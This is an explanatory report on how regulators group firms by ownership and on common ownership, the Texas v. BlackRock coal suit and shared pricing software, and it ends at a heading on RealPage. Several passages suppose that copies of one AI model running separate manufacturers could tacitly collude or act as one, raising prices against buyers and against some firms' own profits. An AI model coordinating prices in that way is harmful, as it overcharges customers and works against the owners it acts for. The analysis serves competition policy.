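# Separately Owned Firms Acting as One: Algorithmic Collusion, Common Ownership and Shared AI Systems

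## Separate firms, common control and how regulators tell them apart

Regulators often have to decide which companies to treat as one. A competition authority reviewing a merger needs to know which firms in the market are already under one owner's control, and a takeover regulator needs to know whether two shareholders are buying on each other's behalf. In both cases officials start from ownership. They count two firms as one if the same person or company holds a large enough stake in both, and otherwise count them separately and expect them to compete.

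That method assumes that whoever owns a firm also decides what it does. Firms now leave some of those decisions to software, including agents built on large language models (programs trained on text), which can act on a goal stated in plain words. Firms with different owners may then act together for reasons unrelated to ownership. They may use pricing software from the same vendor. Their pricing algorithms may learn to respond to one another and keep prices high. Or they may run copies of one model, which reach the same decisions without any contact because they are identical. An older concern is that investment funds hold shares in several competitors at once, but those holdings at least appear in shareholder lists.

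Suppose an industry has 40 manufacturers that make the same product and have equal market shares. Each has its own owner, who has no stake in any of the others. All 40 use AI systems to run pricing, purchasing and production. Many of these systems are copies of one model, and the rest learned from similar data in similar ways. Now suppose that 20 of the firms come to behave as a single actor, so that their decisions serve one aim even when this reduces profits for some of them. It is harder to say whether AI-run firms could go that far than whether they would charge similar prices. But if they did, an official with a complete list of shareholders would still count 40 independent firms.

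### Grouping firms by ownership

Ownership-based attribution means grouping firms under one controller when equity or voting links between them pass a set threshold. As a procedure it runs like this:

1. List the firms in the market, their shareholders and whoever can appoint their directors.
2. Draw a link wherever a stake or a voting right passes the threshold.
3. Put all the firms that the links connect, directly or through a chain, into one group.
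4. Add up the capacity or sales of each group and treat the total as one firm's.

US merger notification works in a similar way. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large enough deal must notify the government before they close it. Under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules, an ultimate parent, which nobody else controls, and every entity it controls directly or indirectly count as one "person". Control means holding 50% or more of the votes, or having the contractual power to name half or more of the directors. In an example from the rules, corporation A holds all of B, 75% of C, 50% of D and 30% of E. A, B, C and D form one person, which excludes E even though A may well be E's largest shareholder.

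The rules credit an investor with everything held by the entities it controls, even if it is entitled to only part of their profits. In another of the FTC's examples, an investor is entitled to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership is entitled to a third of the profits of another business. The investor will receive only a third of that business's profits, but it counts as the controller because it is credited with the partnerships' combined two-thirds share. Groups can also overlap. When two companies each own half of a joint venture, the venture belongs to both companies' groups.

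### Thresholds in 2026

The 50% test still governed US merger notification in July 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners. Other regulators draw the line lower. Under the British Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022), which amended the country's takeover code, one company controls another if it has an interest in shares carrying 30% or more of the votes, or in a majority of the equity. The Panel also presumes that two companies are acting together if one has an interest in 30% or more of the other's equity. The threshold for this presumption was 20% until 20 February 2023, so a 25% stake no longer triggers it.

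To check for money laundering, the European Union tries to identify the people who own or control a company. The European Parliament's *Prevention of the use of the financial system* (2024) summarises a regulation that defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds 25% or more of the shares or votes, directly or indirectly, or who controls the company by other means. That definition applies from 10 July 2027. Until then the threshold is "more than 25%", as the legal news site Lexgo explains, and for high-risk sectors the new threshold could be as low as 15%.

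The choice of threshold can change how many firms a regulator counts. If one investor held 35% of the votes in ten of the 40 manufacturers, a regulator using the 50% test would still count 40 separate firms, while one using the 30% test would count 31, the largest with a quarter of the market.

Some laws define control by power over a company rather than a fixed percentage of its shares. According to Competition Policy International, control in EU merger law means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company through shares, contracts or any other means, with no minimum stake. In the US rules for screening foreign investment, *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) also defines control as a power, "whether or not exercised". Such tests can cover a controller who owns very little, and the EU test can cover one who owns no shares, such as a supplier with a strong enough contract. But both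 tests require somebody to hold the power, and there may be no such controller if 20 copies of one model make the same decisions only because they are copies.

One provision of British takeover rules goes further in putting decision-making ahead of ownership. If a client gives an independent fund manager absolute discretion over dealing, voting and accepting offers, the Takeover Panel treats the manager, rather than the client, as having an interest in the shares. An owner who gives an AI system control of a factory has done something comparable. The comparison is limited, because a fund manager is a legal person whom a regulator can question, and because the rule does not settle whether two copies of one model would count as one manager or two.

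All of these tests need data, and less of it is now available in the United States. The US Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that US companies would never again have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and that FinCEN would delete what US persons had already filed. The Treasury called the requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said that dropping it would not compromise national security. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must still disclose the position. But that rule does not cover most private manufacturers.

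Better records would not help with the 40 manufacturers, however. A perfect register would show 40 owners, and it would be correct.

### What a missed group does to measured concentration

Competition authorities commonly measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued in December 2023 classifies a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. The department considers a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800. The 1,800 threshold dates from the 1982 guidelines. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023, and Chambers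 reported in July 2026 that the 2023 guidelines continue to shape merger review.

Each of the 40 manufacturers has 2.5% of the market, so the concentration score is 40 × 2.5² = 250, which is very low. If 20 of them act as one, the group has 50% of the market and contributes 50² = 2,500. The 20 independent firms contribute 20 × 2.5² = 125, which brings the true score to 2,625. Buyers would face a market slightly more concentrated than one with four equal firms, which scores 2,500, but the official statistics would still show 250.

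If k of the 40 firms act as one, the index is

250 + 6.25 × k × (k − 1).

The index is 1,750 with 16 firms in the group and 1,950 with 17, which puts it above the 1,800 threshold. Under a separate test in the guidelines, regulators presume harm if the merged firm's share exceeds 30% and the index rises by more than 100 points. A group of 13 manufacturers would meet that test with 32.5% of the market, although the index would be only 1,225. An ordinary merger between two of the 40 firms would add 12.5 points, far too little to raise concern.

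These presumptions apply to mergers, and the merging firms can rebut them. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. If the AI systems of twenty manufacturers drift into joint behaviour, the firms have not acquired anything and have no merger to notify, so nothing would prompt officials to do the calculation.

The figure of 2,625 is also based on the assumption that joint behaviour is all or nothing. Firms might take some account of each other's profits, but less than merged firms would. Economists describe this with a profit weight, which runs from 0 for an independent firm to 1 for a full merger.

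### Two firms, worked through

Concentration figures show how few decision-makers a market has. They do not show what those decision-makers do to prices, and for that a market of two firms is enough. Each firm produces at zero cost and sells

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. When a firm raises its price by 1, it loses two sales. One goes to the rival, and the other disappears because the buyer goes without.

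Suppose first that the firms compete. Each picks the price that earns it the most, taking the other's price as given. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm's profit is p × (12 − 2p + r). Profit is highest when 12 − 4p + r = 0, so the firm's best price is 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If the rival charges 8, the best reply is 5, and the best reply to 5 is 4.25. As the firms keep replying to each other, their prices approach 4. The best reply to 4 is also 4, so when both charge 4, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. This is the competitive price, or Nash price, named after the mathematician John Nash. At this price, each firm sells 8 units and earns 32.

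If one owner instead has both firms and charges the same price p at each, each firm sells 12 − p units and earns p × (12 − p), which is largest at a price of 6. At that price, each firm sells 6 units and earns 36. The owner charges more than the competitors did because some buyers who leave one firm when its price rises go to the other, and the owner still receives their money, whereas a competing firm would lose it.

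| Prices | Units sold | Profits | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 (Nash price) | 8 each | 32 each | 0 |
| Both charge 5 | 7 each | 35 each | 0.75 |
| Both charge 6 (joint-profit price) | 6 each | 36 each | 1 |
| One charges 6, the other 4.5 | 4.5 and 9 | 27 and 40.5 | 0.44 (average) |

Any price above 4 is supracompetitive in this market. Raising the price by half, from 4 to 6, cuts sales by a quarter and increases the firms' profits by only an eighth, and buyers lose much more than the firms gain.

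The last column gives the profit gain index, which researchers use to compare pricing experiments across markets with different costs and demand:

(actual profit − Nash profit) ÷ (joint-profit maximum − Nash profit).

A score of 0 means competition, and 1 means that the firms earn what a single owner would. At a price of 5 the index is (35 − 32) ÷ (36 − 32) = 0.75. The price has gone only halfway from 4 to 6, but the firms already have three quarters of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near its peak. Profit falls again beyond the peak, and at a price of 7 each firm also earns 35. An index of 0.75 can therefore correspond to a price of either 5 or 7, so a study that reports the index also needs to report the prices.

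### Why competition law turns on agreement

The bottom row of the table shows why separate firms struggle to keep a price of 6. If one charges 6, the other earns the most by charging 4.5, which gives it 40.5 instead of 36 and leaves the first with 27. Both firms would rather both charge 6 than both charge 4, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

Firms can deal with the temptation to undercut through explicit collusion, which means coordination by agreement or communication between competitors. For example, the two managers telephone each other and settle on 6. In tacit collusion, the firms instead hold prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's prices, with no agreement or communication. Suppose each firm charges 6 for as long as the other does, and goes back to 4 for good if the other undercuts. A firm that undercuts gains 4.5 once and then loses 4 in every later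 period. Unless it cares very little about the future, it will keep its price at 6.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as Chambers summarises it, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The managers who telephoned have made such an agreement. Firms that only watched each other's prices have not breached section 1, because tacit collusion alone is not an agreement.

A buyer could fairly object that the price is 6 whether or not the firms agreed on it. The best defence of the legal line is that courts can enforce a ban on agreements more easily than a ban on tacit collusion. A court cannot tell firms to stop responding to each other's prices, because those responses also produce the competitive price of 4. It would have to forbid only the responses that lead to 6, which would require knowing demand and costs well enough to work out that the price should be 4. That is price regulation,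 and judges are badly placed to do it. An agreement is a separate act, with participants and usually some messages, and a firm can obey a ban on it by not making one. Tacit collusion can still do harm, and the defence looks weaker if software lets many firms collude tacitly where only a handful of human managers could before. Courts have already had to consider what counts as an agreement when competitors take their prices from one vendor's software.

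US law also has provisions that cover more than agreements. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and its wording does not mention agreement. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation and attempts at it as well as conspiracies. But cases about prices charged by several independent firms are usually brought under section 1, and a prosecutor who uses it against the 20 manufacturers has to show that they agreed.

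Takeover law has the same difficulty. The Takeover Panel defines people acting in concert as those who co-operate, under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)", to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for one. To avoid having to prove an understanding every time, the Panel presumes one among certain groups, including a company and its directors, a company and its pension schemes, and close relatives. The presumptions do not cover companies merely because they use the same software.

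Suppose that each of the 20 manufacturers buys 2% of the votes in a British supplier, for a total of 40%. A group acting in concert that reaches 30% must make a cash offer for all the remaining shares, according to the law firm Wedlake Bell's account of the code's 2026 amendments. If the 20 had an understanding, they would have had to bid at the fifteenth purchase, or just after. If 20 similar AI systems each rated the shares as cheap and bought them independently, there would be no duty to bid, even though the supplier's board would face the same block of votes.

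### Similar behaviour, coordinated behaviour and common control

Arguments about AI and competition tend to treat these as the same thing. Similar behaviour is the weakest of them and means only that firms make the same choice, for whatever reason. In the earlier two-firm example, if the cost of a unit rises from zero to 3 for both firms, the Nash price rises from 4 to 6. Each firm, acting alone, now charges what a single owner would have charged when costs were zero. An observer who missed the rise in costs would calculate a profit gain index of 1, when its true value is 0. Copies of one model might match each other in every decision, and this need not hurt buyers. For example, copies that underestimate demand will all charge too little.

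Firms' behaviour is coordinated when their choices depend on one another in a way that keeps them at an outcome they would otherwise leave. This includes both explicit and tacit collusion. Each firm still pursues its own profit, and it keeps its price at 6 because it expects to lose by undercutting.

Under common control, one decision-maker settles what all the firms do. With two identical firms, the result can look just like successful collusion, since the price is 6 in both cases. The difference appears when the firms' costs are unequal. Suppose the first firm's cost stays at zero and the second firm's is 4 per unit. In competition they earn about 41.1 and 9.1. A single owner would charge 6 at the first firm and 8 at the second, which shifts buyers towards the lower-cost firm. The profits become 48 and 8. The total rises from about 50.2 to 56, but the second firm earns less than it did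 in competition. A single owner can impose that lower profit on the second firm, whereas an independent firm that cared only about its own profit would not accept it without a payment from the other.

Equal prices at 20 AI-run manufacturers would show only that the firms behave similarly. Evidence that they punish undercutting would point to coordination. To show that they were a single actor, an investigator would need to find some of them giving up profit to benefit the rest, with no prospect of compensation.

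Ownership-based attribution can also group firms that compete with each other. A holding company may own two firms outright and leave their managers to compete. The price would stay at 4, but regulators would still group the two firms, because these rules define control by who has the power, whether or not they use it.

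## How shared shareholders can soften competition

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold stakes in competing firms. Common ownership may weaken competition between those firms even when the investors control none of them. Most large listed companies in the United States share owners with their rivals, because an index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, which includes several airlines and several banks.

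Julio Rotemberg's 1984 paper, *Financial Transaction Costs and Industrial Performance*, explained how shared shareholders could soften competition. He assumed that managers act in their shareholders' interests. Shareholders who own only one firm want it to take customers from its rival whenever that is profitable. Shareholders who own both firms lose on one holding some of what they gain on the other, so they do better if both firms compete less aggressively. For this to happen, each manager only needs to know who the shareholders are and want to please them. The managers don't have to talk to each other or receive instructions from shareholders.

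### From shareholdings to a profit weight

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop turned this idea into a formula in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). They distinguished a shareholder's claim on a firm's profit from any control it has over the firm's decisions.

For each shareholder, let h₁ and h₂ be the fractions of firm 1 and firm 2 that it holds, and let v₁ be its share of the control over firm 1. Its income from the two firms is h₁ × (profit of firm 1) + h₂ × (profit of firm 2). The manager of firm 1 adds up these incomes across all shareholders, counting each in proportion to v₁. Dividing the total by the sum of v₁ × h₁ does not change which decision is best, and it leaves

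profit of firm 1 + κ × profit of firm 2,

where κ = (sum of v₁ × h₂) ÷ (sum of v₁ × h₁).

This κ is the profit weight. Shareholder records list h₁ and h₂, but no register lists v₁, so researchers usually assume proportional control, meaning that an investor with 10% of the shares has 10% of the control.

Suppose a fund holds 10% of each of two firms. Each firm also has a 20% shareholder who owns none of the other firm, and thousands of small investors hold the rest. Only the fund holds shares in both firms, so the top sum is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The bottom sum includes the same 0.01 and the 20% shareholder's 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The small investors add almost nothing because their stakes are tiny and the sum squares them. So κ = 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2.

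If there are no 20% holders, and 9,000 investors with 0.01% each own the other 90% of each firm, the squares of their stakes add up to only 0.00009. κ then rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.01009, or about 0.99, even though the fund's holding has not changed.

In the two-firm market whose price is 4 under competition and 6 under a single owner, the weight translates directly into a price. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, a small increase in p changes the firm's own profit at the rate 12 − 4p + r. It changes the rival's profit at the rate r, because the rival gains one buyer for each unit of price, and that buyer pays r. The manager stops raising the price where 12 − 4p + r + κr = 0. When both firms charge the same price, this gives

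p = 12 ÷ (3 − κ).

An agent that expected its rival to copy its price changes with probability κ would reach the same formula for a different reason.

| Other owners of each firm | Who controls the firm | κ | Price | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 20% holder and small investors | The 20% holder alone | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A separate 20% holder and small investors | All holders, in proportion | 0.2 | 4.29 | 0.27 |
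| Small investors only | Managers who care only about their own firm | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Small investors only | All holders, in proportion | 0.99 | 5.97 | About 1 |

The fund holds 10% of each firm in every row, but the outcomes range from full competition to almost exactly what a single owner would choose. Most of the dispute about common ownership is about which row most closely matches real companies.

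The last row is hard to believe. The fund has a tenth of the votes, and the owners of the other nine-tenths want their firm to compete as hard as it can. Yet the formula gives the fund nearly all the weight in the manager's decisions, because it counts each investor's money at stake as well as its votes, and no small investor has much at stake. Even a fund with only 1% of each firm would produce a κ of about 0.5 and a price of 4.8. Defenders of the formula can reply that small investors seldom vote, so a manager who wants to keep the job should please the few investors who do. That is plausible for the election of directors, but less so for thousands of routine pricing decisions that no shareholder ever sees.

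The weight can also exceed 1. If the fund holds 10% of firm 1 and 20% of firm 2, and all other shareholders are small, κ for firm 1 is about 2. Its manager would then give up a dollar of the firm's profit if doing so earned the rival more than 50 cents. A firm that did this would be acting as part of a single actor, at the expense of the holders of its other 90% of shares, who would have good grounds to sue.

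O'Brien and Salop also used the weights to adjust the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. For every ordered pair of firms, their modified index adds κ × (first firm's share) × (second firm's share) to the ordinary index. Two equal firms score 5,000 on the ordinary index. With a κ of 0.2 they score 6,000, and with a κ near 1 they score close to a monopoly's 10,000. An industry of 40 equal manufacturers scores only 250 on the ordinary index. A κ of 0.2 between every pair raises the score to 250 + 0.2 × 40 × 39 × 2.5² = 2,200, well above the 1,800 threshold, even though the shared fund holds only a tenth of each firm.

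### Airline fares and cereal prices

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the theory on US airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They followed air routes from 2001 to 2014 and compared fares on the same route as the common-ownership part of the modified index rose or fell. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. In the two-firm example, a κ of 0.2 raises the price by 7%, so an effect of this size does not require a κ near the one in the table's last row.

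Fares on a route might rise for some other reason that also changes the route's common-ownership index. To address this, the three economists used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager. The purchase combined two large portfolios of airline shares, and fares on particular routes were not the reason for it. Fares rose more on routes where the purchase increased common ownership more.

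Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-analysed the data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The modified index combines profit weights with the airlines' market shares on each route, and only the weights depend on who owns the airlines. They separated the two and found that the correlation with fares came from the market shares. They also objected to the assumption that shareholders kept control of an airline while it was in bankruptcy. Several large US airlines went bankrupt in those years, and the original result was sensitive to this assumption.

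The point about market shares is more damaging. An airline that cuts its fares usually gains market share, so a statistical link between fares and an index built from market shares may have nothing to do with ownership. O'Brien himself, with Keith Waehrer, had warned about this in 2017 in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership: We Know Less than We Think*. The test based on the Barclays deal is less affected by this problem, but the deal coincided with a recession and several airline mergers, which affected some routes more than others. The airline evidence is not robust enough to support a figure such as 3% to 7%.

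Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal without using the index in their 2021 paper, *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*. They used supermarket sales data to estimate how shoppers respond to prices. Given those responses, each theory of how the manufacturers behave implies a mark-up, and subtracting the mark-up from the price gives an implied cost. If a theory is wrong, its implied costs move with things that should not affect costs. On this test, the theory that manufacturers maximised only their own profits fitted the data better than the theory that they used the common-ownership weights.

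The cereal test covered one industry and compared specific weights, so it could have missed a smaller effect. But a broader study points the same way. *Common Ownership and Competition in Product Markets* (Andrew Koch, Marios Panayides and Shawn Thomas, 2021) looked across US industries and found no robust link between common ownership and either profitability or prices. Its estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out even modest effects on average.

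These results matter more because the incentives have grown so much. In *Common Ownership in America: 1980–2017*, also from 2021, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated that the average profit weight among S&P 500 companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. In the two-firm example, that increase would raise the price from 4.29 to 5.22. They attributed the trend mainly to the general spread of diversified investing, of which BlackRock and Vanguard are only the latest examples. They assumed proportional control, so the weights describe what managers would do if the theory were right. If managers had come to value a dollar of a rival's profit at 70 cents, studies such as the one on cereal should have found it easily.

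### How an owner who says nothing could have an effect

Many economists doubt the theory because they cannot see how the owner's interest reaches the person who sets prices. Index funds do not tell airlines what fares to charge, for example. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz argued that the link is managers' pay, because common owners have less reason to insist that it strongly reward performance. Managers with weaker rewards work less hard to cut costs, and firms with higher costs charge higher prices.

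The two-firm example shows why such owners might accept this. Suppose both firms have a cost of 1 per unit and compete normally, so each earns about 26.9. If the first firm's manager cuts its cost to zero, that firm's profit rises by about 7.3 and the rival's falls by about 1.9. A shareholder who owns only the first firm would approve a bonus of 6 for this, but a shareholder with equal stakes in both firms would refuse, because the combined gain is only 5.4. The manager is still trying to maximize one firm's profit, and nobody has asked for higher prices.

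Antón and his co-authors compared US companies over time and also tracked firms before and after a shift in their common ownership. They found that top managers' wealth depended less on their own firm's performance where common ownership was greater. This channel could operate even if the cereal result is correct, because a method that infers costs from prices would count a slack manager's extra costs as ordinary costs.

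*Common Ownership and Executive Incentives*, by law professor David Walker, had already argued in 2019 that executive pay is an implausible way for common ownership to reduce competition. Boards design pay packages, fund managers mostly just vote on them, and American executives still hold large amounts of their own company's shares. A weaker link between pay and performance may also have causes unrelated to rivals, such as diversified investors watching each company less closely.

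In *A Tale of Two Networks*, a working paper first issued in 2022, Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino estimated how large the total loss from common ownership might be. They modelled US listed companies as two overlapping networks, one of shared investors and one of competing products, using the similarity of companies' product descriptions to measure competition. In the model, common ownership does harm where companies that share investors also compete. The estimated loss rose from 0.3% of the total gains from trade in 1995 to more than 4% in 2021, and other assumptions about corporate governance gave between 1.9% and 4.4% for 2021. These estimates assume that managers give weight to the profits of other companies their shareholders own. The paper does not test that assumption, so the evidence against it in particular industries also counts against the 4% estimate.

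### Texas v. BlackRock

In November 2024, while economists were debating whether silent owners affect prices, eleven American states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that these owners had not been silent (Climate Litigation Database, *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*). Two more states joined within months. All three companies manage funds for other people. BlackRock is the largest such manager in the world, with more than $15 trillion, according to Bernd (2026) in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*.

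The states accused the three managers of using their shares in competing coal companies to hold down coal production. They allege that each manager violated section 7 of the Clayton Act in how it acquired and used its shares, and that the managers violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing with one another to pressure the coal companies.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) sets out the allegations. The managers held shares in nine listed coal producers, together owning between 24.94% and 34.19% of seven, and 10.85% and 8.30% of the other two. BlackRock was the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine. The managers joined climate initiatives whose members promised to work towards net zero emissions, and BlackRock and Vanguard joined one of them on the same day. BlackRock and State Street then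 voted against some coal company directors over climate disclosures, and Vanguard allegedly told several companies that it expected them to produce less. From 2019 to 2022, the coal companies' output fell by about 18–19% while market prices rose by about 21–25%.

The companies were large enough for such a cut to matter. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC and DOJ File Joint Statement of Interest*, they held 63.5% of the alleged market for southern Powder River Basin coal and 46% of the alleged market for thermal coal, which power stations burn.

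In May 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC, which were not parties to the case, filed a statement of interest supporting the states. They argued that investors can violate section 7 by using stakes in several competitors for anticompetitive ends, and that a public, industry-wide initiative can be illegal even if its members have a social purpose. The department called the filing the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on common shareholdings, in a release quoted by Mintz's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission File Statement of Interest* (2025). According to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC file statement of interest over antitrust safe harbors* (2025), the agencies also accepted that the law protects most index investing and useful advocacy on corporate governance.

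ICI (2025), the funds' trade association, immediately objected that managers do not own the assets they invest in. This affects the formula as well as the law, because a fund's profits belong to its customers and the manager earns a small fee. If the manager in the first worked example counted only a hundredth of the fund's profits as its own, κ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.0025, and the price would hardly differ from 4. However, a manager has a duty to act for its customers, who do own both firms.

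Judge Jeremy Kernodle let nearly all of the case proceed on 1 August 2025, dismissing only some of the consumer protection claims. At that stage, he had to assume that the states' factual allegations were true, so the ruling decides what would be illegal and leaves open what happened. Three of his conclusions bear on attribution:

- An investor does not need control of a company to violate section 7. The Supreme Court had found a stake of 23% sufficient in 1957, when the chemical company du Pont held that much of General Motors.
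- Holding shares counts as acquiring them, so the states can challenge stakes that the managers built up years ago.
- The exemption for passive investors has two conditions. The investor must buy solely for investment, and must not use the shares, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. A passive investor can lose the exemption later.

On the Sherman Act claim, the judge found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The managers had acted in parallel, and he cited other facts that made an agreement more likely, including their shared moral commitment to fighting climate change. That shared commitment is weak evidence by itself, since two investors with the same belief might join the same initiative without consulting each other. The managers' signed public commitments are better evidence. *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (Hanawalt and Fitch, 2026) criticised the antitrust claims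 as imprecise.

The states also have to show that the managers caused the fall in output. The price of coal rose, which fits a squeeze on supply better than a loss of customers to wind and solar power, which should have lowered the price. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless argues that cheaper renewable energy surely explains the fall. A squeeze on supply need not have come from shareholders, though. Mines had cut back during the pandemic, and natural gas became much more expensive in 2021 and 2022, which sent power companies back to coal. The states' best evidence is that privately held producers in the Powder River Basin increased their output over the same period. The three managers had no listed shares to vote in those companies, but the difference in output could also reflect differences in the mines or in access to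 finance.

Vanguard left the case in February 2026. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it pays $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it will not try to direct companies' strategies, nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It must leave climate groups that set emissions targets, and it must give the states documents and up to three depositions for use in the case. By the end of June 2027, it will also try to let investors in funds with at least half of the relevant assets choose how the fund votes on their behalf.

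Farah (2026) reported in *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard* that Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, called the settlement one of the most significant actions of its kind, while Vanguard said the settlement reaffirmed existing practice. Ropes & Gray, in *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026), agrees with Vanguard and finds that the terms mostly match industry norms.

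For economists, the most important part of the settlement is that Vanguard keeps its shares, although the original complaint asked for divestiture. If common ownership works through managers knowing who their owners are, a promise to stay quiet changes nothing. The voting provision could have some effect, because it takes control from the fund manager without changing the fund's claim on profits. If the fund in the first worked example passed half of its votes to thousands of small customers, κ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11 and the price from 4.29 to 4.15. Without the 20% holders, κ would stay close to 1 even after the votes were passed on.

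BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the states' lawsuit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to narrow it, arguing that claims based on electricity purchases are too remote from coal (Koenig, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Want GOP States' ESG Suit Pared*). The states opposed the motion in April, and the two managers pressed it again in May (Law360, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*).

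Texas has since taken BlackRock off its blacklist of companies it accused of shunning fossil fuels, and Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election to succeed Paxton. In early December, Paxton was dropping high-profile lawsuits before leaving office (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). Johnson has said he will review all of Paxton's suits, including this one if Paxton has not already dropped it. Twelve other states signed the complaint and could carry on without Texas.

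A victory for the states would do little to settle the economists' dispute, because the case concerns pledges, votes and meetings, all of which leave records. The manager Rotemberg describes softens competition without any of these. An investor that never used its shares to influence a company would also have a strong claim to the exemption for passive investors.

### Public links below every threshold

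The links between the coal companies were visible in the public disclosures that large shareholders must make. Under ownership-based attribution, though, they would still have counted as nine separate companies. The three managers together held at most 34.19% of any one company, so no manager came near the 50% test. A regulator with a 30% threshold could have grouped some of the companies, but only if it treated the three managers as one investor.

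Under proportional control, the theory does not require fund managers to act together. If three funds each hold 10% of both firms and all other shareholders are small, κ is close to 1 even if the funds have never communicated.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. BlackRock alone holds more than 5% of most large companies listed in the United States, so a regulator using a 5% rule would put most of the country's big airlines, banks and retailers into a single group, including rivals that clearly compete for customers. Profit weights avoid this because they measure how closely firms are connected, but to use them, a regulator would first have to decide how much control a 10% shareholder has.

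## How a shared pricing vendor can coordinate its customers

Competitors with no investors in common may still get their prices from the same software company. This link is more direct than a shared shareholder, because a fund that would profit from softer competition depends on managers noticing its interest, whereas pricing software gives each manager a price to charge, often several times a day. Lawyers call coordination through a common third party a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the third party as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. The competitors need not own shares in one another or speak to each other, and their only visible connection may be that each pays the same vendor for a licence.

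### From private data to a recommended price

Guests of several Atlantic City casino-hotels described such an arrangement when they sued the hotels and Cendyn, whose Rainmaker software recommends room rates. Their account, as it appears in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), runs as follows:

1. Each hotel connects Rainmaker to its booking system, which continuously sends Cendyn the hotel's current prices and occupancy. Outsiders cannot see these figures.
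2. The software analyses them together with the same private figures from competing hotels and other data on supply and demand.
3. Several times a day, it works out an "optimal" rate for each hotel.
4. The rate goes straight into the hotel's system, and guests pay it unless someone at the hotel changes it.
5. Changing it takes a special override, which Cendyn tells hotels to keep for extreme circumstances. Cendyn also scores each hotel on how often it overrides.

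By the guests' account, the hotels accept 90% of the recommendations.

Software like this can keep prices up through the private data it pools, the objective it is set to maximize, or features that discourage price cuts. A vendor could build in any one of these without the others. Their effects differ, as shown by the two-firm market with a competitive price of 4 and a joint-profit price of 6.

Pooling data does not necessarily raise the average price by itself. Suppose the 12 in each firm's sales formula is instead 9 in weak months and 15 in strong ones. Competing firms that cannot tell whether a month is weak or strong charge 4 every month. If a vendor pools their bookings and tells them which it is, they charge 3 in weak months and 5 in strong ones, and the average is still 4.

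Private data do more harm when firms are already trying to keep the price at 6, because the data expose secret discounts. A firm that undercuts a rival charging 6 gains 4.5 in each period until the rival notices, and loses 4 in each period afterwards. If the rival notices after one period, undercutting is a mistake for any firm that values the next period's profit at more than 53% of this period's. If the rival takes 12 periods, the threshold rises to 95%, so many more firms would be tempted to undercut. Better data can also make collusion harder. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make undercutting more tempting when buyers are about to pay high prices.

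The software's objective matters more. A program that finds each client's best price, taking the rival's as given, will lead both firms to 4. A program that maximises the clients' combined profit will recommend 6, even if it uses the same data and shows the clients the same screen. A program can also reach 6 by accident. If both firms have long followed one program, their prices have risen and fallen together, so in the sales records a firm loses one customer each time its price rises by 1. It would lose two if it raised its price alone. A program that doesn't account for the rival's simultaneous price changes will recommend 6 to each firm as the best price for that firm alone.

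A price floor can also coordinate the firms' prices without any joint objective. Suppose the program calculates competitive prices but never recommends less than 4. The firms still charge 5 in strong months, but in weak months they charge 4 instead of 3, which raises the average to 4.5. In the weak months they collect 89% of the extra profit that a single owner would make.

### The RealPage case

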